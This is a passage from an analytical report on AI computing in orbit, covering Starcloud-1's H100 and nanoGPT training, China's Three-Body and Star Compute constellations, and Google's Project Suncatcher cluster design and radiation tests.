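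The satellite also trained a model with nanoGPT, a compact program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small language models. Parameter's *Nvidia Chip Powers Breakthrough Space AI Training Mission* reports that the training text was Shakespeare. nanoGPT includes an example that trains a network of about 10.7 million parameters on Shakespeare to predict the next character, which takes roughly three minutes on an A100, the H100's predecessor.

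If Starcloud used that example with its standard settings, the run took about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each character processed in training. The model has 10.7 million parameters, and training processes 5,000 batches of 64 passages, each 256 characters long, or 82 million characters in all. An H100 working at full efficiency could do that in seconds.

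The run shows that a complete training loop works in orbit on a standard data-centre GPU. The chip calculated the model's errors, worked out how to correct them and updated the parameters thousands of times. This went further than the cloud-detector experiment aboard D-Orbit's spacecraft, which trained only a final layer. But that experiment came first, so Johnston's claim that Starcloud was "the first to train a model in space" is true only of complete language models.

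Larger training jobs depend on things that this run did not test. It used one chip, so it did not test links between chips or satellites. It was probably too short to require steady cooling or recovery from a checkpoint after a fault. It also provides little evidence about the effects of radiation, because few particles would have hit the chip in that time. A more informative test would repeat the same run for weeks, in orbit and on an identical chip on the ground, with the same random numbers. If the software is set up to give exactly repeatable results, the two models should match to the last digit, and any difference would point to a silent error.

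### Eight hundred years to a legal threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The fastest H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training. At 40% of that speed, the low end of what large training runs achieve, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The time to the threshold is

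10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 800 years

Even an H100 that ran nonstop for five years would get 0.6% of the way, and Starcloud-1 would get less far because it can't run continuously. The Shakespeare example is about two billion times too small. Regulators don't need to worry about this satellite being used to train powerful models.

That reassurance does not apply to Starcloud's planned satellites. Starcloud-3 is supposed to supply 200 kW, enough to power 1.7 of the 120 kW server racks that van Berkel uses for comparison. At the same 40%, one rack would reach the threshold in about nineteen months, so one Starcloud-3 could reach it in just over eleven if all its power went to computing.

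In SpaceNews' May 2026 interview, *Starcloud's path to 88,000 computing satellites*, Johnston said that Starcloud won't train models in space "anytime soon" because that would mean docking satellites into one large structure. He had told Sequoia Capital that a leading model needs a site at least as big as the largest on Earth, perhaps 300 MW, which would take 1,500 Starcloud-3 satellites. He also expects training to shrink to less than 1% of all AI work. His argument about docking is convincing for the largest models, but the EU threshold is far lower. A 300 MW site with the same racks would pass it in under six hours.

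### What others have confirmed

Outsiders have confirmed that the satellite exists, where it is and that its radio works. The *STARCLOUD-1* page of SONIK, a network of ground stations that listen for satellites, lists signals up to 7 November 2026, a year after launch. Over the previous 30 days, 64% of the network's 74 attempts to hear the satellite succeeded. A working radio means that the satellite still has power and a functioning main computer, but outsiders can't infer anything about the H100 from it.

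The evidence for the computing comes from Starcloud and from partners and journalists who repeat its account. Nvidia supplied the chip and has since invested in the company. Starcloud's mission page quotes praise from Hassabis, Karpathy and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Starcloud is unlikely to have invented the results outright, since Hassabis and Karpathy would have reason to object if their own models had not run. But none of the three gives a measurement.

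The often-repeated claim that the H100 is 100 times more powerful than any GPU previously in space comes from an article Nvidia published before the launch. It can therefore only be a comparison of specifications, and the article doesn't name the chip the H100 was compared with.

Johnston described the satellite more modestly than some headlines did, telling McKinsey that "calling it a data center is a stretch" and that it would be more accurate to call it the first satellite with data-centre-grade GPUs.

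### Errors, uptime and ageing

The only public operating data on the H100 comes from the Sequoia Capital interview, in which Johnston said the chip had not had a single fault that required a restart. He said the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention. He did not say how many hours the chip had run, so the absence of faults is hard to interpret. If it had run continuously for six months without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as six a year, at the usual 95% confidence. If it had run for an hour a day over the same period, the lack of faults would rule out only much higher rates.

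Counting restarts also misses silent errors. Johnston argues that these hardly matter for language models, because a model picks its words partly at random and writes a different poem each time, so a flipped bit only produces another poem of the same quality. This is true of many flips, but a flip in the wrong place can corrupt the probabilities that the model uses to pick its words. If it hits a stored parameter and error correction doesn't catch it, it affects every answer until someone reloads the model. Johnston's argument also doesn't cover the work that Starcloud sells first, such as finding ships in radar data, where there is a correct answer.

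Reliability matters more to Starcloud's business than any other technical question. Johnston says that a failure rate 10% higher than on the ground would wipe out the savings on energy, because the chips cost so much. One chip can't show whether Starcloud meets that standard. The random scatter in a count of failures is about the square root of the count, so it takes around 400 failures to measure the rate to within 5% and detect a 10% difference. If we assume for illustration that 5% of chips fail each year, that means watching 8,000 chips for a year. Starcloud-1 is also an imperfect guide to later satellites, which are to fly higher and over the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection from radiation, while Starcloud-1 warms and cools about fifteen times a day as it passes in and out of shadow.

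### Starcloud-2

The next satellite, Starcloud-2, is the first that Starcloud intends to run as a business. It is designed to supply 8 kW and weigh 450 kg, according to Astronomy Prints (2026). The American Bazaar lists its planned cargo as a server blade from Amazon's cloud division, a bitcoin-mining computer and several GPUs, including one from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

Starcloud-2 has not flown. Parameter gave its launch date as October 2026, but in May Johnston said "eight months", which meant early 2027. In August, *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on shared flights in 2027.

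The most important new part is the radiator. Starcloud-2 will pump liquid past the GPUs and out to a large panel that unfolds in orbit, so it should compute without the pauses that Starcloud-1 needs. At 60 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, radiating 8 kW of heat takes about 6.3 square metres of two-sided panel, plus extra area to offset heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. Johnston told SpaceNews that the design weighs about a tenth as much per watt as the radiators on the International Space Station and costs about a hundredth as much. Starcloud has tested it in vacuum chambers.

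For larger satellites, Johnston has suggested heat pumps, which would take coolant at 60 °C and raise the radiator to 100 °C, so that each square metre emits 57% more heat. The pump needs power, which also ends up as heat in the radiator. For a 200 kW satellite, a perfect heat pump would need 24 kW and a real one perhaps twice that. With the real pump, the radiator would shrink by about a fifth, from 159 to 126 square metres, but the satellite would need nearly a quarter more electricity.

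Starcloud plans to serve other spacecraft first. Johnston says a radar satellite can collect 5 gigabytes a second but often sends only one gigabit a second to the ground, so each second of data takes 40 seconds to send. Starcloud wants such satellites to send it their data by laser and get back a short answer, such as a ship's position. Johnston says Starcloud-1 has already analysed radar data and worked for military customers. This work can earn 100 to 1,000 times as much per GPU-hour as computing on the ground, and he expects the contracts already signed to pay for Starcloud-2.

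### The money and the missing rockets

Investors have valued the company based on much larger plans. Reuters' *Starcloud reaches $1.1 billion valuation as AI space race heats up* (2026) reported a $170 million round in March. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026) reported another $250 million, with Nvidia and Cisco among the new investors, bringing the total raised to $450 million. The valuation more than doubled in under five months, although Starcloud launched nothing in that time.

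Starcloud aims to provide 20 GW of computing from up to 88,000 satellites and has asked the US regulator for permission. The two satellites it has booked add up to 16 kW, about one part in 1.25 million of that goal.

In the long run, Starcloud would rather supply power, cooling and connections than run its own cloud service. Customers would install their own chips and sell the computing. Johnston concedes that nobody will trust Starcloud with their chips until it has shown several times that the system works. He also told McKinsey that the company encrypts sensitive jobs so that it doesn't know what it is running. If so, a regulator couldn't find out from Starcloud either.

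This depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Johnston expects it to carry 50 Starcloud-3 satellites at a time and to make launches cheap enough for orbital data centres to compete with those on the ground. Filling the constellation would take 1,760 launches. Because the satellites last about five years, replacing them would then take about 350 launches a year, almost one a day. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud-3 was planned for 2028, but he told SpaceNews that Starship would probably not carry commercial customers' satellites until 2029 or 2030.

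If there are delays, he plans to keep launching small satellites like Starcloud-2 for as long as necessary. That is sensible while shared flights are available. But Dina reports that Falcon 9, which launched Starcloud-1, is due to retire in 2028, and that Starcloud has set aside part of the August money for launches it has not yet been able to secure.

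## China's Three-Body Computing Constellation

On 14 May 2025, nearly six months before Starcloud-1 flew, a Long March 2D rocket carried 12 computing satellites into orbit from Jiuquan in north-west China. The project is called the Three-Body Computing Constellation (China Daily, *China launches space computing satellite constellation*, 2025). Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou with provincial backing, leads it. ADA Space, a Chengdu start-up also known as Guoxing Aerospace, built the satellites, and according to CGTN (2025) the lab supplied their AI computers and communication modules.

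ADA Space counts the same 12 satellites as the first group of its own programme, Star Compute, which has caused confusion about the size of the project. After the launch, China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* attributed the 2,800 figure to both partners, but later sources give 2,800 as ADA Space's plan and about 1,000 as Zhejiang Lab's.

ADA Space has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. According to the business section of its May 2026 draft prospectus, *業務* (2026), a state-owned company in Sichuan leased ten satellites through a firm that keeps legal title until the company has paid off the lease. A research institute in Zhejiang, almost certainly Zhejiang Lab, ordered two more, plus payload services for ten. The legal owner, the user, the operator and the supplier of the computer can therefore be four different organisations.

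### Five quadrillion operations a second

The prospectus puts the combined computing power of the 12 satellites at up to 5 POPS, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* reports that each satellite has 744 TOPS (7.44 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) of computing power and an AI model with 8 billion parameters. Twelve such satellites would total 8.9 POPS, so perhaps only some of them carry the 744 TOPS computer. Four of those computers and eight of ADA Space's previous model, rated at 248 TOPS, would add up to 4.96 POPS, though this split is only a guess.

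Neither figure is directly comparable to the 10¹⁵ operations a second of Starcloud's H100, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits each number has. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 16-bit number 65,536. Halving the number of bits typically lets a chip do about twice as many operations, because smaller numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic. A trained model usually still works well with its parameters rounded to 8 bits. Training mostly uses 16 bits or more, because it makes many tiny adjustments that coarse rounding would erase.

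Figures in TOPS or POPS normally refer to 8-bit whole numbers, while the H100's 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the fastest H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵. The fair comparison is

5 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5

so the 12 satellites together have the nominal computing power of two and a half H100s. Even that may flatter them. Chip makers often quote a figure twice as high again, on the assumption that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. If ADA Space counts this way, the answer is 1.25.

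The satellites can exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits per second and store 30 TB in total, according to Electrical e-Library's *The space computing satellite constellation*, which takes its figures from SpaceNews. The laser links are fast enough to share images and results but too slow for training one large model across several satellites.

### Fires, water and weather

Zhejiang Lab has used the satellites mainly to analyse data collected in space. Its staff described two tests in *三体计算星座*, a China Youth Daily report (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026). On 12 November 2025, satellites taking routine pictures found a fire in north-west China and marked the burning points and the smoke. On 6 February 2026, three satellites mapped water together. They collected and processed images, exchanged data, ran a model on it and sent down a map that identified the important bodies of water, even under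 ice.

This is the same kind of work that Φsat-2 does, except that several satellites cooperate. eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) reports laser or radio links among six of the twelve satellites after nine months. Two satellites with X-ray detectors also classify gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant explosions, with a reported accuracy of 99%, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many bursts they classified.

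The constellation had ten AI models in orbit in February (Seibo, 2026, *China tests AI satellite swarm for space-based computing*) and 20 by late July. On 24 July a Kinetica-1 rocket added two satellites. One carries weather models and is to send down forecasts instead of raw measurements. The technical lead told 汪 and 盛 (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, that the usual process takes several hours, and that in theory the satellite could use data from a single orbit to deliver a forecast each time it passed over China. One developer expects its model to cut the time to minutes. But these faster forecasts may be less accurate, because a single orbit covers only one strip of the atmosphere, while ordinary forecasts start from data on the whole globe.

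Zhejiang Lab argues that ground stations can't keep up with the data satellites collect. eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) quotes an estimate that one observation satellite can produce 100 TB a day, more than the 76 TB that Turyshev's laser could send to one ground station.

### Uploading Qwen3

ADA Space has concentrated on general-purpose language models. In November 2025 it uploaded Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, to the first group of satellites. *全球首次!通用大模型太空在轨部署成功* (管, 2026) describes several tests in which operators on the ground sent a question to a satellite, the model answered it in orbit, and the satellite returned the answer, all in under two minutes.

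ADA Space did not say which Qwen3 model it used, what it asked the model or how fast the upload was. Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the achievement depends heavily on the size. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 GB. Sending it over BUPT-2's uplink, which runs at 200 kilobits per second for about 50 minutes a day, would take nearly eight weeks. The smallest model would take four days. ADA Space must have used either a much faster uplink or a small model.

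In China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026), ADA Space's executive vice-president, Wang Yabo, called this the first time anyone had sent a general-purpose large model from the ground to a working constellation. Starcloud's earlier model doesn't contradict the claim, because it was already aboard when its satellite launched. Replacing a model after launch is useful because the satellites are meant to last three to five years and language models go out of date much faster. ADA Space also says it ran a language model in orbit in October 2024, a year before Starcloud. The company history in its prospectus, *歷史、發展及公司架構* (2026), lists two later tests. In January 2026 the satellites ran UI-TARS, a ByteDance model that interprets images, and in March a robot on the ground used their computing power. A robot within reach of a mobile network would get its answer sooner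 from a nearby computer, so the service makes most sense at sea or in remote areas.

### Libra

On 14 October 2026, a Zhuque-2E rocket from the private company LandSpace launched eight more ADA Space satellites. Global Times' *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* lists in-orbit training, laser links and liquid cooling among the planned tests. Global Times' *China’s ‘star compute’ project completes AI model training tests in orbit* reported results within six weeks of the launch. One of the eight satellites, Libra, has a nominal speed of 32 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit floating-point operations a second. By the conversion above, that equals 16 H100s, or eight if the figure includes operations skipped because they involve zeros.

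Sixteen H100s would draw about 11 kW, so the claim is roughly consistent with Libra's liquid cooling, which ADA Space rates in the 10 kW class. Radiating 10 kW at 60 °C takes at least 8 square metres of two-sided radiator. ADA Space says its satellites total nearly 50 POPS, equivalent to about 25 H100s. If that total includes Libra at full speed, Libra alone provides nearly two-thirds of what the company calls the world's largest computing constellation in orbit.

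Libra trained Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, and the model's error rate fell steadily. This was a far more demanding test than Starcloud's nanoGPT run. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone take 64 GB. Training needs several times that to hold the corrections and running averages used to update them, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100, so several chips on the satellite almost certainly had to work together. The test did not involve links between satellites.

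It was still a short demonstration. At 40% of nominal speed, the run comes to about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take nearly 290,000 such runs. Running nonstop, Libra would reach the threshold in about 25 years, or 50 if it trained at 16 bits. The times differ because the AI Act counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision.

In a release under the name Adaspace (2026), ADA Space calls the 45-minute run a record and contrasts it with about 15 minutes for a Google prototype. The company also says the cooling can support continuous operation. A run of several days would show this, but a 45-minute run can't. It is also unclear whether the satellite trained the model from scratch or did the much easier task of adjusting Alibaba's finished version.

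The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, carried out the tests and concluded that the approach is "initially feasible". This evidence is better than Starcloud's, which comes from the company and its partners. CAICT is independent of ADA Space, but not of the government policy supporting the company's work. It hosted the January seminar at which ADA Space announced the Qwen3 upload, and its parent ministry had selected the company's orbital computing project for a national programme in June 2025.

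### Whose chips

ADA Space has not named the maker of its AI chips, which matters because US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its prospectus describes a GPU for the AI work and an FPGA for handling commands and preparing data. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire by software. The prospectus also mentions off-the-shelf computing modules with backups, and an outside supplier that develops such modules for the company.

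Zhejiang Lab has been more open about the second spacecraft launched in July, which carries a GPU from the Chinese chip designer MetaX (沐曦). On launch day, one of the partners described the flight as a key step for the domestic computing industry. He also said the mission had verified the chip's reliability in orbit, which can only have been an aim at that point.

### Plans for thousands

Zhejiang Lab wants about 1,000 satellites by around 2032, enough for one to pass over any point on Earth every three minutes. At the 2025 launch, its director, Wang Jian, gave the computing target as 1,000 POPS. By February 2026 the reported target was 100 quintillion operations a second, a hundred times as much. Either the plan grew or one of the two English reports mistranslated the figure.

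ADA Space plans to operate 2,400 satellites for inference and 400 for training, at altitudes of 500 to 1,000 km. About 1,000 would be in orbit by 2030 and all 2,800 by 2035. The table converts the published figures into H100 equivalents at 8 bits, assuming they all refer to 8-bit operations.

| System | Quoted figure (POPS) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 satellites | 5 | 2.5 |
| Libra | 32 | 16 |
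| Star Compute, November 2026 | nearly 50 | about 25 |
| Zhejiang Lab target, 2025 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Zhejiang Lab target, 2026 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Star Compute, 2,400 inference satellites | order of 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Star Compute, 400 training satellites | order of 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The last row is the hardest to believe. It implies 1,250 H100s on each training satellite, which would draw about 875 kW. That is more than four times the power of Starcloud-3 and, by Turyshev's figures, would need nearly 5,000 square metres of solar panels. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but ADA Space's strongest satellite so far has little more than a hundredth of the computing power planned for each training satellite.

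The prospectus is much more cautious than the roadmap. ADA Space says it has clearance for 3,156 satellites from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body that coordinates radio frequencies and orbits. But China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has approved only 60, and the company aims to launch its first 100 by the end of 2028 if it gets further approvals. Reaching 1,000 by 2030 would then mean launching 900 satellites in two years. In 2025 the company delivered 12 satellites at an average of 18.7 million yuan (about $2.6 million) each. At that price, 2,800 would cost 52 billion yuan, some 75 times its annual revenue, and they would need replacing every three to five years.

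Launches are another risk. The prospectus summary, *概要* (2026), reports that a rocket failed on its first flight in January 2026, destroying two uninsured experimental satellites belonging to ADA Space.

Other Chinese organisations are working on parts of the same problem. The Beijing government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) describes a centre that opened in June to link companies along the supply chain and develop chips for space. ADA Space has a joint laboratory with Shanghai Jiao Tong University that also covers chips. Wuhan University's Dongfang Huiyan satellites are observation satellites with edge processors, not orbital data centres, and carry onboard AI for monitoring water, crops and minerals. According to Global Times' *China’s Smart Dragon rocket delivers 2 AI-empowered smart satellites to orbit*, partners in Uzbekistan and Indonesia helped write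 the software.

### What it is for

The constellation's published work is civil and includes work on the fire, the water map, the gamma-ray bursts and the weather forecasts. Zhejiang Lab says it will open the satellites to researchers around the world. But the constellation's current uses are a poor guide to its later ones. Wang Jian told reporters that there was no hurry to decide what it is for, and compared it to electricity, whose inventors could not have imagined the washing machine.

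*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, states that China is using the constellation to build orbital computing into a broader military and intelligence strategy. The institute's overview offers no evidence for this. *Orbital geopolitics*, from MERICS, a German think tank on China, gives evidence that Chinese satellite internet, a different system, serves both civilian and military ends. The constellation's technology could also serve both. ADA Space's prospectus lists target recognition among the abilities of its AI satellites, and software that finds a fire and sends down its coordinates could do the same for a ship. The prospectus names no military customer, though a company might well leave one out.

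The evidence for industrial policy is the strongest because it consists of approvals and purchases. The industry ministry selected the project and the planning agency approved the satellites. The state company that bought ten of the first 12 also rents an exhibition hall and offices to ADA Space, whose gross margin on sales to that company was only 4.7% in 2025. But state support has not meant close supervision. ADA Space admits that five satellites it built before December 2023 never received a required approval, and it expects a fine of at most 300,000 yuan.

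Private investors put in another 3.55 billion yuan in April 2026, but customers for the computing itself are harder to find. In 2025, 63% of ADA Space's revenue came from products such as 3D city models and software for local governments, tourism and games. Most of the rest came from selling satellites. The company lost 256 million yuan that year.

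## Google's Project Suncatcher: many satellites as one cluster

With its research project Suncatcher, Google wants to spread one training job over dozens of satellites, which the largest models would require, whereas Libra trained a model on the chips of a single satellite. Google announced the project in November 2025 and launched a first small satellite in October 2026. The design comes from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, whose paper has since passed peer review at the journal *Joule*, according to Semana's *La apuesta de Google por llevar la inteligencia artificial al espacio ya* (2026).

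### Why training needs fast links

In each training step, every chip runs its own batch of text through the model and calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The chips then average these changes, so that every copy of the model stays identical, before starting the next step. A chip that finishes early has to wait for the rest.

For a model the size of the one Libra trained, a set of corrections takes up 64 GB, as much as the parameters. In the usual method of averaging, each participant sends about twice that, or 128 GB. Suppose each satellite is one participant and needs one second for the calculation. The exchange would take about ten seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second laser, leaving the chips idle over 90% of the time. At the 10 terabits per second that Google's team wants, the exchange would take a tenth of a second.

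That target roughly matches the bandwidth between TPUs on the ground, where each chip can exchange hundreds of gigabits per second with its neighbours. A satellite with 50 TPUs and a 10-terabit-per-second link would have 200 gigabits per second for each chip.

### Eighty-one satellites in free fall

The example cluster flies at an average height of 650 km in a dawn-dusk orbit. All 81 satellites share one orbital plane. Sunlight hits that plane almost at a right angle, so the satellites don't shade each other. They occupy every point of a square grid within five grid spacings of the centre.

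The satellites can't hold a rigid grid, because each follows its own orbit. They stay together because the time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends only on the length of its orbit's long axis. The satellite at the centre flies a circle, and one at the rim flies a slightly stretched ellipse whose long axis equals the circle's diameter, so both return to their starting points together after about 98 minutes.

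The satellites move relative to each other during each orbit. A satellite at the rim traces an ellipse around the centre of the cluster. At its lowest point it is 500 m below the centre and moving faster, so it pulls ahead. A quarter of an orbit later it is 1 km in front and climbing. It then passes 500 m above the centre, drops to 1 km behind and returns to where it began. The others follow the same pattern, each on its own scale. The distance between neighbours goes from about 100 m to 200 m and back twice per orbit, at a relative speed of roughly 10 cm per second.

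If the Earth were perfectly round and had no air, this pattern would repeat forever without fuel. The Earth's bulge distorts it predictably. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found in a numerical simulation that slightly changing the shape of the ellipses reduces the drift to under 3 m/s a year for a satellite 1 km out. Correcting that for five years would take a total velocity change of at most 15 m/s, which is tiny for an electric thruster.

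Control errors are a bigger worry. If a thruster pushes a satellite forward by 1 cm per second too much, the satellite rises into a slightly longer orbit and falls about 175 m behind in one lap, more than the distance to its nearest neighbour. The thin air at 650 km also slows the satellites unevenly, and its density changes with solar activity. The team proposes a flight-control program that learns to plan the corrections, but the team has only simulated the motion, and no constellation of this size has flown so close together.

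The alternative to a cluster is one large structure. Johnston of Starcloud thinks that training in space would mean docking satellites together. Google's design avoids that assembly but requires constant steering. Outside Google, *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) also proposes formation-flying satellites in dawn-dusk orbits, as the data-centre layer of a larger network.

### How distance sets the data rate

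A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a distant receiver catches only a little of it. For long distances, the received power is

Pᵣ = Pₜ × Gₜ × Gᵣ × (λ / 4πd)² × L

where Pₜ is the transmitted power, Gₜ and Gᵣ describe how tightly the two telescopes focus, λ is the wavelength, d the distance and L the share of light that survives other losses. Google's example uses a 5 W laser at 1.55 micrometres, telescopes 10 cm wide and a loss of half the light. At 5,000 km, the beam has spread to a spot at least 95 m in radius, and the receiver collects 1.6 millionths of a watt.

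The data-centre transceivers that Google wants to use need to receive about 196 photons per bit to distinguish the signal from noise. The data rate therefore depends on the received power, and halving the distance quadruples the rate until the equipment reaches its limit. The transceivers use 24 wavelengths of light, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. This requires about 0.24 milliwatts of received power, which by the formula is available at distances up to about 400 km. The paper gives a more cautious figure of about 300 km.

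Satellites that are much closer can use several beams side by side. A beam from a lens of radius a stays about as narrow as the lens for a distance of

πa² / λ

which is 5 km for a lens 10 cm wide. A lens half as wide works over only a quarter of the distance, but four of them fit into the same area, and each can carry its own 9.6 terabits.

| Distance | What limits the link | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
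| 5,000 km | received light (1.6 microwatts) | about 64 gigabits per second |
| 1,000 km | received light (40 microwatts) | about 1.6 terabits per second |
| 300 km | 24 colours in one beam | 9.6 terabits per second |
| 1.25 km | four parallel beams | about 38 terabits per second |
| 0.32 km | sixteen parallel beams | about 154 terabits per second |

Laser power alone does not require a cluster as small as 1 km in radius. Satellites 300 km apart on the same orbit could nearly reach 10 terabits per second and would maintain their spacing far more easily. But each would have only two neighbours, and the signal would take a millisecond per hop instead of under a microsecond. The case for flying closer depends on needing more bandwidth than one beam can carry. Universe Today's *Google's Plan for Space-Based Computing* gives the requirement as tens of terabits per second, which would take parallel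 beams.

Much of the reason for tight formations would disappear if training methods that need less communication between satellites worked well for the largest models. The paper cites one such method, DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model for many steps and only occasionally merge the results. Google's team mentions these methods as a way to tolerate network faults. But if each satellite could hold a whole copy and merge once every few hundred steps, even a 100-gigabit link would cause little delay.

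In a laboratory bench test with off-the-shelf parts, the team reached 800 gigabits per second, about a twelfth of what the full set of colours should carry. The test showed that the transceivers, which normally send light down a glass fibre, also work through open air.

The equipment in the bench test was stationary, however. In the sixteen-beam version, each beam should land within about 1 mm of the centre of a lens 2.5 cm wide. At 100 m, this allows a pointing error of about 12 millionths of a radian, while the direction to the neighbouring satellite changes by about 1,000 millionths of a radian every second. Tracking looks feasible because this motion is smooth and commercial terminals already point more precisely over thousands of kilometres. Vibration from pumps, thrusters and turning mirrors is harder to predict on the ground.

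### The proton-beam test

Google tested its Trillium TPU and the server that controls it at a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The team ran the chip at full power and aimed protons of 67 million electronvolts at it from below, because the main heatsink on top would have blocked them. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover both the processor and its memory. The chip took about 45 seconds at the highest intensity, and about six hours at the lowest, to receive the 750 rad that Google expects over five years.

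Meanwhile, the chip ran memory tests, pure calculations and a complete language-model workload. Besides the total dose that the memory and the rest of the chip could take, the team recorded how much radiation it took, on average, to cause each kind of fault. At Google's estimate of 150 rad a year, its figures imply the following rates:

| Fault | Dose per fault | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|
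| Silent wrong result | 14–20 rad | 8–10 per chip |
| Memory error that error correction can't repair | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip |
| Server crash from its main memory | 400 rad | 0.4 per server |
| Server crash from its processor | 450 rad | 0.3 per server |
| Crash of the TPU itself | about 5,000 rad | 0.03 per chip |

The errors in the second row may be the most troublesome for training. They are at least noticeable, but each one stopped the test, and one stopped chip can hold up all the others. If each of 81 satellites carried 50 TPUs, one of these errors would occur in the cluster about every 38 minutes.

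Under Turyshev's formula for lost time, the cluster would make no progress if every such error stopped the whole job and checkpoints were saved only once an hour. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and recovery takes ten, the best interval between checkpoints is about nine minutes, and the cluster would still lose half its time. Cutting recovery to one minute would reduce the loss to about a quarter. Software that restarts only the affected satellite, or memory with stronger error correction, would reduce it further.

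These rates could be wrong in either direction. The beam contained only protons, while cosmic rays in orbit include heavier particles that leave denser trails of charge. The team also could not count errors that the memory corrected itself, because the firmware reports them only above a limit set by the manufacturer.

### The first satellite

Google originally planned to start with two satellites in 2027. Kumari's *Project Suncatcher* reports that the company added an earlier flight to collect data in orbit. In *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026), Travis Beals, who leads the project, announced the launch on SpaceX's Transporter-18 shared flight on 1 October. The rocket released the satellite about 61 minutes after liftoff, and Google then confirmed contact, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*.

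The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Beals called it "a very minimal test" in WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), and it is meant to operate for a year. Getting it ready took about three weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). During a pass over a ground station, the team sent up a request for a haiku about being in space. Gemma 4, installed before launch, wrote one, which the satellite sent down over Svalbard.

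*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026), posted on 30 October, called the satellite's poem the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. The claim is limited to TPUs, so it does not conflict with Starcloud having run a Gemma model on an Nvidia chip a year earlier. The poem has the correct five, seven and five syllables, so the model was not badly corrupted, but a few flipped bits could easily go unnoticed in a poem.

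The satellite can run only one TPU at a time, and only for 15 to 20 minutes. WXXI News attributes this to heat, and The Vanguard USA to the power supply, which is at most 1 kW. Both may be right. According to Information Age's *Pings in space*, a TPU gives off over 100,000 W of heat per square metre and a radiator can shed only about 300 W per square metre, so the heat has to spread over an area more than 300 times that of the chip. Beals told WXXI News that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite.

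So far, the flight has shown only that the chips survived launch, when single components may experience 50 to 100 times the force of gravity, and that one of them can run a trained model. This doesn't support Information Age's report that Google has confirmed the viability of large-scale AI data centres in space. Even a completely successful flight wouldn't test training on several chips, which Libra has already done for 45 minutes.

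Google may learn less about radiation from the flight than one might expect. If one TPU runs for 20 minutes in each orbit, it will work about a fifth of the time. At the error rate from the beam test, Google would see about two silent errors in the year, with a one-in-six chance of seeing none. Neither result could confirm the rate. The chips would also receive only 150 rad in a year behind 10 mm of aluminium, far below the 2,000 rad at which the memory began to malfunction. The flight is a better test of cooling, because a few weeks of temperature readings can show whether the heat pipes and radiators perform as they did in the vacuum chamber.

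### Two satellites, then a cluster

The two linked satellites are due in 2027. De Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* reports that Planet will base both on its new Owl model, with larger solar arrays. They are meant to test laser links and, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025), whether those links can support machine-learning tasks shared between the satellites.

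Two satellites are enough to test whether lasers can stay locked on as the distance and direction between the satellites change, and whether thrusters can hold a formation against real air resistance. They can also train one small model together. A fair test of Google's design would require the pair to fly a few hundred metres apart and sustain terabits per second for weeks, with every interruption recorded. A short exchange at a high peak rate would add little to the bench test.

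A full cluster has problems that a pair of satellites cannot reproduce. Most satellites in the grid have eight neighbours, and data for distant ones has to pass through those in between. Synchronised training also depends on every satellite working at once. If each satellite worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, all 81 would be working simultaneously only 44% of the time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest spare chips as the simplest remedy, but the software would also need to keep running when a satellite fails.

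A satellite that loses its thrusters endangers the rest, because it drifts through the formation and can't get out of the way. The paper suggests adding a sideways swing to each orbit, so that the satellites don't all stay in one plane. That would make collisions less likely, but the lasers would have to follow a more complicated motion.

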